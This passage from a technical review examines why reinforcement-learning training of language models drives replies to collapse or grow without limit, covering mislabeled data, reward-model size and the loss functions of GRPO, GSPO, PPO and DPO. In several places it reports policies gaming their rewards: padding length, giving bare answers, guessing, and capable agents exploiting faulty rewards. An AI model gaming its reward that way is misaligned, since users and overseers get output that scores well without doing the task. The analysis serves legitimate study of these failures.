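Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method also assumes an edit can change a reply's length without changing its content. If GPT-4o-mini dropped a useful explanation while shortening a reply, the change in the reward model's preference was justified, and the new label is wrong. A classifier checked the edits, but it could only test whether the meaning stayed roughly the same. The retrained model also received hundreds of thousands of extra comparisons, many of which trained it to detect missing or false details,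 and the study did not include a run with those comparisons alone.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published attempts to remove a bias from preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed the bias without shifting it to another feature. Shorter replies with a higher win rate are a good sign that a correction worked, but a policy could also win by sounding more certain or more agreeable.

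### A single example that rewards a bare answer

The clearest evidence that training data cause very short replies comes from RLVR, which uses no preference labels. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trains models on one mathematics problem at a time, repeated at every step, to test the effect of a single example. The main model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained by GRPO with eight replies per prompt and β = 0.001.

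One problem asks for an angle in a figure with two parallel lines, a right angle and an angle of 130°. The correct answer is 40, and a reply containing only that number in a box earned full reward. Over 58 steps of training on this problem, average reply length fell from 510.7 tokens to 45.7, mostly in the first 20 steps.

Accuracy on three other sets of test problems declined later, from 65.0% to 48.4% on MATH-500, from 39.8% to 25.3% on AMC and from 30.7% to 21.9% on OlympiadBench. Because length fell first, the researchers recommend watching it as an early warning. The order also suggests that the policy wrote less because it had learned to skip the working, not because it had become worse at mathematics.

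The researchers connect such damage to the difficulty of the problem. They call a problem easy if the starting model solves it in all eight attempts, hard if it solves it in none, and medium otherwise. They trained on ten problems of each kind, one per run. The starting model scored 64.0% on MATH-500.

| Training problem | Runs | MATH-500 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 65.0% to 68.6% |
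| Medium | 10 | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| Hard, never solved in training | 3 | 62.8% to 64.0% |
| Hard, solved in training | 7 | 48.0% to 71.4% |

Every easy and medium problem helped at least slightly. The hard problems that the model never solved had little effect, since a GRPO group with no right answers gives the model nothing to learn from. Of the seven hard problems it eventually solved, four improved the model and three harmed it.

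The arithmetic of GRPO shows why a lucky answer to a hard problem matters so much. When half the replies in a group are right, each right one receives about +1, but a single right reply among eight receives about +2.6. Whatever that one reply looked like becomes much more probable. When a model can't do the geometry, its working is no more likely to reach 40 than a guess, so the reply that wins may well be a guess. (Subtracting a right angle from 130° happens to give 40.)

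The same work reports that training on hard problems can also lengthen replies, adding connecting words such as "therefore" and "so" but little mathematics. A hard problem can thus teach a model either to leave out its reasoning or to imitate reasoning, depending on which rare reply happens to earn the reward.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* attributes the collapse to a "poisoned training signal", which could mean the example or the program that checked it. Accuracy did not suffer in any of the 20 runs on easy and medium problems, even though the same kind of checker would have accepted a bare answer in those runs too, which suggests that the example was at fault. But the geometry problem is sound, and the answer attached to it is correct. If the checker had required supporting steps, it would not have rewarded an answer of 40 without them, and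 the same example might have been harmless.

The collapse required both the checker and the training examples, so a developer could fix either. Changing the checker can make replies grow out of control, as happened when Yu and colleagues gave points for reasoning in their audio experiments. It is simpler to change the examples, either by dropping problems the model almost never solves or by rewriting them. The researchers rewrote hard problems so that each one gave the original answer and asked for one of the numbers in the question instead. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 36.9% after training on the rewritten problems, compared with 30.9% for the originals. They don't report reply lengths for these runs, so it isn't known whether rewriting prevents collapse.

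Some of the other harmful examples are clearly data errors. In one, a man takes nine pills a day for 14 days at a daily cost of $41, and the question asks how much he spent in total. The answer is $574, but the label is 41. A model therefore gets full reward for stopping a step early and none for finishing the calculation. A better checker of final answers would not help, because it would still compare them with the wrong number.

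## The case that small models are the cause

If a reward for length and a reward for good explanation both fit the same preference pairs, which one a model learns depends on which is easier. Length is easy to learn because a reward model can detect it without following the text, and a policy can change it by shifting the probability of the end-of-sequence token. Telling a sound explanation from an unsound one takes far more capacity. On this view, a small model relies on length because it has little capacity for anything else, and a larger model trained on the same pairs would learn the harder features. The same argument applies to collapse into very short replies, since a bare number in the right format is also simple to produce.

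"Small model" can refer to the reward model or the policy. A small reward model may fail to score good content reliably, so its scores follow length and a policy of any size scores higher by writing more. A small policy may be unable to write better answers even when the reward model is sound, so training raises whatever part of the score it can. A larger reward model would fix the first problem, and a larger policy would fix the second. An experiment can separate the two by changing one model's size while holding the other's size, the data and the training recipe fixed, but few experiments do this.

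### Three sizes of Pythia

The clearest link between size and length comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a 2024 study of Pythia, a family of open models. The team trained versions with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods called IPO and SLiC. All three learn directly from preference pairs. For each reply, they use the log ratio, which is the logarithm of the reply's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The margin m is β times the preferred reply's log ratio minus the rejected reply's. The methods differ only in the loss they compute from it:

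- DPO uses −log sigmoid(m), which keeps falling as the margin grows.
- IPO uses (m − 1)², which is lowest at a margin of 1 and rises again beyond it.
- SLiC uses max(0, 1 − m), which stops changing once the margin reaches 1.

The team tried seven values of β for each combination of loss and model size, trained on the data once, and had GPT-4 compare the new summaries with those in the dataset. Under all three losses, the smallest model moved much further from its reference model than the larger ones did at the same settings, performed worse, and showed signs of over-optimization almost immediately. The largest model was less prone to over-optimization and showed little or none under IPO.

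To measure the role of length, the team sampled replies to new prompts from each trained policy and fitted a straight line:

log ratio of the reply = γ × number of tokens + error

Multiplying the log ratio by β gives DPO's implicit reward, so the line uses only a reply's length to predict how strongly the policy favors it. The slope γ is the average change in the log ratio per extra token. The team then calculated R², the share of the variation in the log ratio that length accounts for. If replies of 20, 30 and 40 tokens had log ratios of 2, 3 and 4, γ would be 0.1 and R² would be 1, because length would predict every value exactly. If the log ratios were unrelated to length, R² would be close to zero.

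The paper plots R² for each size and checkpoint without stating the values, but it reports that weaker models had a higher R², with the one-billion-parameter model standing out most clearly from the other two. It also reports that, at every size, R² was higher in runs with a smaller KL budget, which stayed closer to the reference model. The team hypothesizes that a policy with limited capacity relies more on simple features, whether the limit comes from the model or from the KL budget.

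The second pattern is surprising because developers use the KL penalty to prevent this kind of exploitation, but it would make sense if longer replies satisfied the preference data with little KL divergence. In the simplified calculation earlier, a policy could add 100 tokens to its average reply with a KL divergence of only 0.31. A policy limited to a small change might therefore change length first and content later. Length could then account for most of the change even if the replies did not become very long.

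PPO runs by Singhal and colleagues give this hypothesis mixed support. When they tripled β, length accounted for more of the reward gain on RLCD, as the hypothesis predicts, but for less of it on WebGPT and Stack.

R² is also an imperfect measure of a preference for length. The log ratio is a sum with one term per token. When the policy writes the replies, the average term is the KL divergence per token, which is never negative, so the sum tends to be larger for longer replies even if the policy has no preference for length. Differences between models are more informative than any single value, but the smallest policy had also moved furthest from its reference model, and that alone could have affected its R². The regression also does not show that the smallest model wrote the longest summaries.

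This comparison holds the data, losses and settings fixed, but it cannot separate the policy from the reward model, because in DPO they are the same network. The smallest model may have ranked the preference pairs wrongly, or ranked them correctly but been unable to write the better summary.

### Reward models of different sizes

Gao and colleagues varied the sizes of the policy and the reward model separately in 2022. They kept a GPT-3 policy at 1.2 billion parameters and varied the proxy reward model from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, training each one on 90,000 comparisons. They set the KL penalty to zero in these runs.

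Their curve for the gold score is d × (a − b × log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the same value of a worked for every size of reward model, while b fell steadily as the reward model grew. A modest drop in b raises the peak score considerably. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.8, when the KL divergence is about 20. With b = 0.3, it peaks at 3.1, when the KL divergence is about 106. A larger reward model therefore lets a policy train for longer, and improve more, before its replies get worse.

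Policy size mattered much less. Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger policy started with better replies and gained less from training. But the two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. Results were similar with a three-billion-parameter reward model. The researchers had expected the larger policy to over-optimize sooner.

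Enlarging a DPO model enlarges both its policy and its implicit reward model. If policy size has little effect by itself, as Gao and colleagues' result suggests, the larger Pythia models may do better mostly because they learn more accurately from the preference pairs. This inference is uncertain because Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes and used PPO rather than DPO.

They also found that larger reward models do not help without enough data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, but training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. They found weak evidence that reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons were equally robust, whether they reached that error through size or data. A reward model that fails is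 therefore not necessarily too small.

None of these experiments measured reply length. In a footnote, Gao and colleagues mention other InstructGPT experiments in which optimized policies wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better, but they don't give the models' sizes.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) directly links reward-model size to reply length. The NVIDIA team trained reward models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters from Qwen2.5 models, using 82,000 preference pairs. They then ran GRPO against each one with the same recipe and the same seven-billion-parameter starting policy. The policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer replies when trained against the smallest reward model, while reply length was much more stable with the largest.

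Their quality scores fit this description. The policy trained with the smallest reward model scored substantially lower on Arena-Hard after correction for style, which includes length and formatting. The team also found that smaller reward models' scores depended more on a reply's style than on its overall quality. Ordinary accuracy tests showed little sign of this problem, with the smallest reward model scoring 92.0% on RewardBench and the largest 95.2%.

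This is the best evidence that a small reward model can cause runaway length, because the policy, the preference data and the training recipe stayed the same. But the paper describes the changes in length without giving figures. The reward model that failed also had seven billion parameters, more than any model in the Pythia experiments, so "small" cannot mean a fixed number of parameters. Nor do the scores of small reward models always depend heavily on length. In the tests by Fein and colleagues, length and reward were almost as weakly correlated on chat prompts for Skywork's 0.6-billion-parameter model as for its eight-billion-parameter one, so the developers' selection of training data apparently kept the correlation weak at both sizes.

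The NVIDIA team also improved training with the small reward model by changing the algorithm. Averaging the loss within each reply before averaging across replies helped to suppress growth in length, and limiting extreme rewards extended stable training further. Together, the changes increased it from 350 steps to 950. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without either change.

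### What a 2026 review found

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews how various safety problems change with model size. It lists only a few results on over-optimization, none published after 2024. Larger reward models give higher gold scores, and a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model over-optimizes less than a one-billion-parameter one. But policy size had little effect across the two sizes that Gao and colleagues tested.

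The review also cites Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), who found that more capable agents often exploited a faulty reward more, earning a higher score while doing worse at the real task. The small-model explanation predicts the opposite. A policy needs some ability to find a flaw in its reward, so a larger policy can do worse than a smaller one when the flaw is hard to find. A flaw in how the reward treats length is easy to find, which may be why policies of every size exploit it.

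A common problem in this research, according to Canale, is that policy size and reward-model size tend to vary together. The paper recommends comparing at least five sizes spanning a factor of 100, all with the same data and recipe. Canale considers Pythia a suitable family because all its models were trained on the same data in the same order. But the over-optimization study used only three sizes, spanning a factor of about seven. The four Qwen2.5 models behind NVIDIA's reward models span a factor of ten, and Canale notes that models in that series also differ in architecture and pretraining.

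Canale's preprint also models the effort needed to meet a fixed safety target as a × N^α, where N is model size. In new measurements on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, α was 0.48 for correcting risky stated dispositions, so a model ten times as large needed about three times as much training compute. For correcting false answers, α was −0.05, so the effort hardly changed with size. The result for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, was inconclusive. Canale did not measure reply length or over-optimization, so there is still no comparable law for very short or runaway replies.

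### Collapse below one billion parameters

Le, Do and colleagues (2025) report the most dramatic failures in small policies in *Reasoning Under 1 Billion*. They used GRPO to train three models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with 16 replies per question and a cap of 200 tokens. This is RLVR, which uses no learned reward model, so any effect of size must come from the policy.

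The basic reward gave credit for the right answer, for giving an integer, and for placing the text between the required tags. A second version added a reward based on the length of the reply. The team's own method, Memory-R+, instead looked up a similar question from earlier in training and added rewards for replies that resembled past successes and differed from past failures.

With Qwen2.5-0.5B, the basic reward and the length-based reward produced opposite failures:

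- Under the basic reward, replies shrank drastically, to as few as about 10 tokens in some cases. The integer reward shot up at the same time, because the model had learned to write little except digits. The reward for right answers stayed low.
- Under the length-based reward, replies grew to the 200-token cap early in training, and none of the other rewards improved. The reward for the required tags stayed near zero, which suggests that the software often cut replies off before they were complete.

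Le and colleagues attribute the first failure to how rarely a weak model answers correctly. Suppose a policy gives a correct, readable answer 2% of the time and a bare integer 30% of the time. A GRPO group of 16 replies then has only a 28% chance of containing a correct answer, but a more than 99% chance that some replies earn the integer reward and others do not. As a result, nearly every update pushes the policy toward integers, while most do nothing to improve its mathematics. A stronger policy would get right answers often enough to learn from them.

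The table shows accuracy on GSM8K before training and at the end, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Before training | Basic reward | With length-based reward | With Memory-R+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27.8% | 27.5% | 29.4% | 33.7% |
| Falcon3-1B | 32.9% | 10.9% | 35.3% | 34.0% |
| Llama3.2-1B | 26.3% | 36.2% | 37.6% | 40.5% |

Falcon3-1B lost two thirds of its accuracy under the basic reward, while Llama3.2-1B, a model of similar size, gained almost ten percentage points. Small size alone is therefore not enough to cause the failure. The two models differed in their training prompts as well as their pretraining. Le and colleagues put a worked example in each of Llama's prompts, and without one Llama never earned the reward for a right answer and could not learn. Llama also improved only on problems like those it trained on, and its score on the harder MATH-500 fell from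 17.4% to 15.2%.

Falcon's result is weaker evidence about length than it looks, because the team does not report how long the replies were. The team describes the result as a collapse onto the easier rewards, in which the model learned the format but made no progress on the answers. The test also counted an answer only if it followed a strict format, so some of the lost accuracy may come from correct answers that the software could not read.

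The averages for Qwen2.5-0.5B don't show its collapse either. Each plot of reply length follows one run, whereas the accuracy figures are averages of three. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.3 points with the basic reward, compared with 2.5 points with Memory-R+, so some runs with the basic reward did much better than others from the same starting model.

Changing the reward changed the outcome even when the model stayed the same size. Le and colleagues report no collapse with Memory-R+ in any run. They also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 2,000 harder problems from AI-MO, replacing the integer reward with one for clear reasoning steps. The basic method learned slowly there but did not collapse. The length-based reward made replies too short, whereas on GSM8K it had made them too long. Le and colleagues also changed the problems, the cap and the number of passes over the data between GSM8K and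 AI-MO, so these two comparisons do not isolate the effect of the integer reward.

The study shows that very small policies can collapse into either very short or runaway replies. It doesn't show that a larger policy would have avoided this, because it didn't include one trained with the same rewards and data.

### Failures in larger models

Larger policies can also produce very short or runaway replies. Yu and colleagues' audio model had seven billion parameters, and its replies collapsed or grew out of control depending on the reward. Zhao and colleagues' policy, whose replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, also had seven billion parameters. Phi-4-reasoning, with 14 billion parameters, wrote replies about a third longer on AIME 25 after GRPO.

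*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reports that standard GRPO doubled the reply length of Qwen3-8B, while rescaling the reward kept average length almost unchanged in a policy of the same size. Replies grew throughout training under standard GRPO, but with the rescaled reward they grew at first and then shortened once quality had stabilized. If a model with eight billion parameters were too small to learn anything but length, rescaling the reward should not have helped.

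A very large reward model does not guarantee stable length either. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes RLHF with a 235-billion-parameter reward model that reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two replies before scoring them. The NVIDIA team still used the length controls developed for *Nemotron 3 Nano*, where replies had grown rapidly during RLHF. Most of that growth was in reasoning that the reward model did not judge, and a better reward model cannot directly limit the length of text it doesn't receive. The team reports no *Nemotron-Cascade 2* run without these controls, so it isn't clear how much replies would have grown.

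*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares two seven-billion-parameter reward models. The team trained one with people's written feedback and the other using only which reply won. They then used GRPO to train the same seven-billion-parameter policy against each for 100 steps on the same prompts. The policy trained against the first reward model wrote shorter replies and beat the other in quality by an average margin of 12.92% across four judge models. Since the model sizes were the same in both runs, the difference in length must have come from what the reward models had learned.

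How developers combine reward models also affects reply length. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), PPO pushed replies toward the maximum length, while a conservative method of combining several reward models made them shorter.

### Small models that did not collapse

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) tracks Qwen2.5-1.5B through GRPO training. The model gave more right answers, and their length stayed fairly stable. Average length still increased, mainly because wrong answers became longer. A general lack of capacity does not obviously explain why only the wrong answers became longer. The paper attributes this to the way GRPO spreads a reply's score over its tokens.

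Eisenstein and colleagues trained T5 policies with only 770 million parameters. The policies' summaries became shorter or longer depending on the reward, but did not collapse to a few tokens in either task.

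## The case that the training algorithm causes both failures

Reply length can drift even when the reward is correct and does not depend on length. A training algorithm turns one score per reply into an update for every token, and the usual methods treat long and short replies differently. This explanation does not require biased labels or a small model, and it fits the Qwen2.5-1.5B run in which mainly the wrong answers became longer. The same methods can lengthen or shorten replies, depending on which replies contribute most to an update.

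### Dividing by reply length in GRPO

GRPO's group-adjusted score for a reply is its advantage. A positive advantage makes the reply's tokens more probable and a negative one makes them less probable. Without clipping and the KL penalty, the loss is:

loss = −(1/G) × Σᵢ [ (1/nᵢ) × Σₜ ρᵢₜ × Aᵢ ]

G is the number of replies in the group, nᵢ is the number of tokens in reply i, and Aᵢ is its advantage. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the policy's current probability for token t divided by its probability when the policy generated the reply. The ratio starts at 1, so each token in reply i initially has a weight of Aᵢ/nᵢ, times the factor 1/G that all replies share.

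| Reply | Advantage | Weight per token, 100-token reply | Weight per token, 1,000-token reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | −1 | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Right answer | +1 | +0.01 | +0.001 |

Training pushes down each token of the short wrong answer ten times as hard as each token of the long one, so the policy's wrong answers get longer. It also pushes up each token of a short right answer ten times as hard as each token of a long one, so the policy's right answers get shorter.

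Dividing the loss by the length of the reply gives each token in a long reply less weight. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, object that a longer reply also has more tokens to sum over. The totals are equal, since 1,000 tokens at 0.001 add up to the same as 100 tokens at 0.01. But the policy picks one token at a time. Suppose a solution has already gone wrong after 99 tokens, and the policy is equally likely to end the reply with the next token or to continue to 1,000 tokens. Neither choice can lead to a reward. Yet the loss pushes down the probability of stopping with a weight of 0.01 and that of continuing with a weight of only 0.001, so continuing becomes more likely. Without the division, the two weights would be equal and their effects would cancel on average.

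Dividing by length matters less before a reply is settled as right or wrong. Advantages within a group add up to zero. For example, if one reply in eight is right, it gets about +2.65 and each wrong one gets about −0.38. If short and long replies are right equally often, the upward and downward pushes on an opening cancel on average, whether it leads to short replies or long ones. The bias should therefore act mostly at points where the answer is already right or wrong and only the length is undecided.

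### Removing the division

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues identified this bias while studying DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without SFT. The model's replies had grown steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu, Chen and colleagues argued that some of the growth could come from the loss.

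Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), a corrected version of GRPO, divides every reply's sum over tokens by the same constant, such as the length cap. With a constant of 1,000, each token of a wrong answer gets a weight of −0.001 whether the reply has 100 tokens or 1,000. Dr. GRPO also leaves out the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Without it, a single right reply among eight has an advantage of 0.875 instead of 2.65.

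The team trained a Qwen2.5-1.5B base model on competition mathematics, once with the GRPO loss and once with the Dr. GRPO loss. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and there was no KL penalty. Replies grew longer under both losses as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited their length. On the five test benchmarks, wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and the team reports that accuracy held up. Dr. GRPO also limited growth in a three-billion-parameter Llama model that had extra pretraining on mathematics.

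The reward was the same in both runs, so this is good evidence that the loss can lengthen replies. It doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, since Dr. GRPO removes two divisions at once, but the change was largest in wrong answers, as the derivation predicts.

The correction seems to matter less for accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only the right replies with training on only the wrong ones. Standard GRPO should shorten replies in the first case and lengthen them in the second. Repeating the comparison with the corrected loss produced the same trends in performance, so the length bias could not explain them.

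*λ-GRPO* (2025) describes DAPO as a method that gives every token in every reply the same weight, and proposes learning the weights during training instead. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *R²PO*, kept the division by length but added a small module that makes the replies sampled for training more varied. They report less length bias, which suggests that the mix of replies matters as well as the loss.

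### Why GSPO can shorten replies

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, introduced GSPO because GRPO training often broke down on very large models. They attribute this to the ratio ρ, which differs from token to token and adds noise that builds up over long replies. Because the reward belongs to the whole reply, they replaced the token ratios with one ratio per reply:

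s = (probability of the reply now / probability when the policy wrote it)^(1/n)

The exponent 1/n makes s the geometric mean of the token ratios. If each token in a 1,000-token reply becomes 0.1% more probable, the whole reply becomes about 2.7 times as probable, but s is only 1.001.

The GSPO loss is the average of −s × A over the group. The exponent in s introduces a division by length, so each token gets a weight of about A/n in the gradient. GSPO therefore has the same length bias as GRPO.

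GSPO also clips whole replies instead of single tokens. Once the reply's ratio s passes a limit in the direction the advantage favours, the reply stops contributing to the update. Zheng, Liu and colleagues set the limits at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO's token ratios. GSPO clipped about 100 times as large a share of tokens as GRPO did, but the model trained with GSPO learned faster.

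*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) suggests that this clipping is the important part of GSPO. When the researchers kept the clipping but stopped weighting replies by s, the training reward curve barely changed.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that clipping turns GSPO's length bias into a steady pressure towards short replies. Developers often set the upper clipping limit further from 1 than the lower one, to give promising replies more room to become more probable. Liu, Yin and colleagues set the limits 0.0025 above 1 and 0.002 below it. Because the lower limit is closer, wrong replies reach it sooner, so clipping removes more of them from the update and right replies dominate it.

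Suppose a group has one correct and one wrong reply of 100 tokens, and one correct and one wrong reply of 1,000 tokens. Correct replies have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1, and each token's weight is the advantage divided by the reply's length. With all four replies in the update, the weights on an opening that leads to short replies are +0.01 and −0.01, which cancel, as do the weights on an opening that leads to long replies. If clipping removes both wrong replies, the opening that leads to short replies keeps a weight of +0.01, and the other keeps only +0.001. The policy then shifts towards short replies, although they were no more accurate than the long ones.

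The team's method, LUSPO, multiplies each reply's term in the loss by the reply's length, which cancels the division. The table compares the two methods on validation problems. Accuracy is the average over four mathematics benchmarks for the smaller model and two for the larger.

| Starting model | Length with GSPO | Length with LUSPO | Accuracy with GSPO | Accuracy with LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
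| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 tokens | 3,940 tokens | 37.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 tokens | 11,014 tokens | 68.0% | 80.0% |

Replies were 51% longer with LUSPO than with GSPO for the smaller model and 63% longer for the larger one. Accuracy also rose, so GSPO had probably been suppressing some useful reasoning.

The clearest shortening occurred in the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. The team trained it on questions about diagrams, charts and science, changing only the loss between runs. Replies became steadily shorter under GSPO and longer under GRPO, while LUSPO kept them from collapsing. The reward penalized replies close to the 4,096-token cap, but this penalty was the same in every run, so it cannot explain the difference.

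The model trained with GSPO still improved, although the team calls the result a collapse. It averaged 43.6% on six benchmarks, up from 39.2% before training and close to GRPO's 44.0%. LUSPO reached 45.6%. Reply length also depended on the training data. When the team added mathematics problems that need longer solutions, replies grew under GSPO as well.

These experiments are stronger evidence for the role of the division than for the role of the clipping. LUSPO removes the division but keeps the clipping, and no run tested equal clipping limits.

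Removing the division by reply length shortened replies in the Dr. GRPO experiments and lengthened them in the LUSPO experiments. Both results are consistent with the derivation, because the division lengthens wrong answers and shortens right ones. Liu, Yin and colleagues expect a small net effect in GRPO, where these two effects roughly cancel, and a larger one in GSPO, where clipping makes them unequal.

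Dividing the loss by answer length might also have contributed to the audio model's collapse under plain GRPO, which the reward alone did not explain. Most of that model's answers were right, and the division makes GRPO favour short answers among the right ones. But Yu and colleagues did not try a loss without the division, and the balance between right and wrong answers should have limited its effect.

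### How PPO's value function can shorten replies

PPO can shorten replies through its value function, which predicts the reward at every token. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), Yuan, Yue and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model at ByteDance on competition mathematics. The model wrote out its working, called a chain of thought (CoT), before each answer. A checker scored only the answer, giving 1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong, and the team set β to zero. Nothing in this set-up directly favoured short replies, yet length fell sharply once training began, and accuracy fell with it.

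PPO calculates a token's advantage from the changes in the value function's prediction over the rest of the reply:

advantage of token t = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

Each δ is the change in the prediction from one token to the next. At the last token, δ is the actual reward minus the last prediction. The constant λ, usually 0.95, makes later changes count for less.

The ByteDance team had followed a common practice in RLHF and started the value function as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score complete replies and tends to give low scores to incomplete ones, as in the example from Huang and colleagues. The predictions of a value function copied from it therefore tend to rise along every reply, so most of the δ terms are positive even if the answer is wrong.

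Suppose the prediction rises by 0.01 at each token and the last prediction matches the reward. A token with 100 rises still to come has an advantage of 0.20, while one with ten has an advantage of 0.08. Training then favours early tokens over late ones for reasons unrelated to the answer. Yuan and colleagues conclude that this bias shortens replies.

Their remedy supports that last step, though they don't derive it mathematically. They kept the policy fixed and trained the value function on the policy's replies until its predictions were accurate. When they then started PPO, reply length no longer collapsed.

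Long replies cause a further problem, because λ reduces how much of the final reward reaches early tokens. With λ at 0.95, a token 20 places before the end receives 36% of the final reward, one 100 places before it receives 0.6%, and one 1,000 places before it receives practically nothing. The value function usually learns from these same reduced signals, so it cannot easily learn which early steps lead to a right answer. This decay does not by itself favour short or long replies, but it makes the training of early tokens more vulnerable to the value function's errors.

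The team therefore trained the value function with λ at 1, so that the full reward reached every token, and kept a lower λ for the policy. On AIME problems, ordinary PPO got 5.6% right and GRPO got 35.8%. PPO with the pretrained value function reached 29.4%, and using the separate λs raised this to 41.9%. Setting the policy's λ to 1 as well reduced accuracy to 29.4%, probably because the advantages became too noisy.

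### Whether the sign of the reward sets the direction

Fatemi and colleagues propose a more general rule, in which negative rewards lengthen replies and positive rewards shorten them. For PPO with λ below 1, they show that the average loss over a reply of T tokens is roughly proportional to:

−R / (T × (1 − λ))

R is the final reward minus the value function's last prediction. The formula leaves out a limited error from the earlier predictions. With λ at 0.95 and R at −0.5, it gives a loss of 0.1 for a 100-token reply and 0.01 for a 1,000-token reply. Training lowers the loss, so Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours the long reply. With R at +0.5, the losses are −0.1 and −0.01, so the short reply has the lower loss.

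This result also depends on dividing by length. The formula contains T because the loss is an average over the reply's tokens. If the loss were a sum, the formula would give about −20 × R at any length well above 20 tokens. Liu, Chen and colleagues point out that the PPO objective doesn't include this division, but they found it in all five open-source PPO programs they examined. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it does no harm because every block of text has the same length.

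To test the rule, Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every reply received a reward of −0.5. Over the run, replies grew longer and the loss fell. That correlation is weak evidence, because the formula makes the loss fall whenever replies get longer, whatever the cause. The growth itself is better evidence, because the reward was the same for every reply and so didn't favor longer ones.

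The effect should fade as the value function improves. Once it correctly predicts −0.5, R is zero and the formula no longer favours any length. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that R has the same sign as the reward.

Replies became shorter when the problems were solvable. Fatemi and colleagues trained the model on three sets of four AIME problems, which it initially solved 16%, 25% and 37.5% of the time. In every set, length fell as accuracy rose, with both PPO and GRPO. PPO training on eight other problems cut the model's average reply on MATH-500 from 4,842 tokens to 1,965. Accuracy fell by 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points on the three mathematics benchmarks for this model and a larger one, though the team describes it as stable. The overall averages rose only because of gains on a set of science questions.

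The team interprets the shortening as an effect of the positive rewards, but the model may have learned to avoid dead ends, which are both long and wrong. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) urges similar caution about training runs with explicit length penalties, noting that reply length often rises and then falls during reinforcement learning and that a short context limit can also affect it. A fall in length is therefore not enough to establish what caused it.

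In GRPO the sign of the raw reward has no effect, because subtracting the group's average removes any constant. If all the replies in a group are wrong, every advantage is zero. Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on four unsolvable problems and report that it quickly converged on replies of fewer than 80 tokens, although their plot tracks the minimum length. They suggest that short replies reduced the KL penalty, the only part of the loss that remained. That explanation seems incomplete, because a policy that still matches its reference model has no KL penalty to reduce.

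### Summing over tokens in DPO

DPO does not calculate advantages, but reply length still enters its loss. A reply's log ratio, which compares its probability under the policy and the reference model, is a sum over its tokens. DPO's margin is therefore:

m = β × (sum of log ratios in the preferred reply − sum of log ratios in the rejected reply)

Suppose the preferred reply has 200 tokens, the rejected reply has 50, and β is 0.1. If training raises every token's log ratio by 0.01, the summed log ratios rise by 2.0 and 0.5, and the margin, which is β times their difference, grows by 0.15. The loss falls even though the policy has learned nothing about why the preferred reply was better.

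If the preferred reply is the shorter one, the same change reduces the margin by 0.15, and lowering every log ratio would increase the margin. If the log ratios were averaged instead of summed, neither change would affect the margin.

The probabilities at each step must add up to 1, so a policy can't raise them all, but it can make continuing more probable than stopping. In a preferred reply of 200 tokens, the text continues at 199 steps and ends at one, and DPO raises the probability of each token with equal strength. A rejected reply of 50 tokens lowers the probability of continuing at only 49 steps.

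Zheng, Liu and colleagues included the exponent 1/n in GSPO partly because of this property of sums and products. Without the exponent, changes in the probabilities of a few tokens could greatly change a reply's ratio, and replies of different lengths would need different clipping limits.

DPO's sum follows from the theory, unlike GRPO's division. The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues requires the probability of the whole reply, and an average would break the link with the original RLHF objective. Some later versions of DPO correct for length anyway.

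DPO sums log-probabilities over the tokens in a reply, which makes it sensitive to differences in length, but the preference data determine whether replies get longer or shorter. If longer and shorter replies are preferred equally often, and the differences in length are similar in both cases, their effects roughly cancel. In the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues used, longer replies were preferred more often, and DPO lengthened replies on all three. That result supports the data as the cause as much as it supports the algorithm.

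### How much carries over to RLHF

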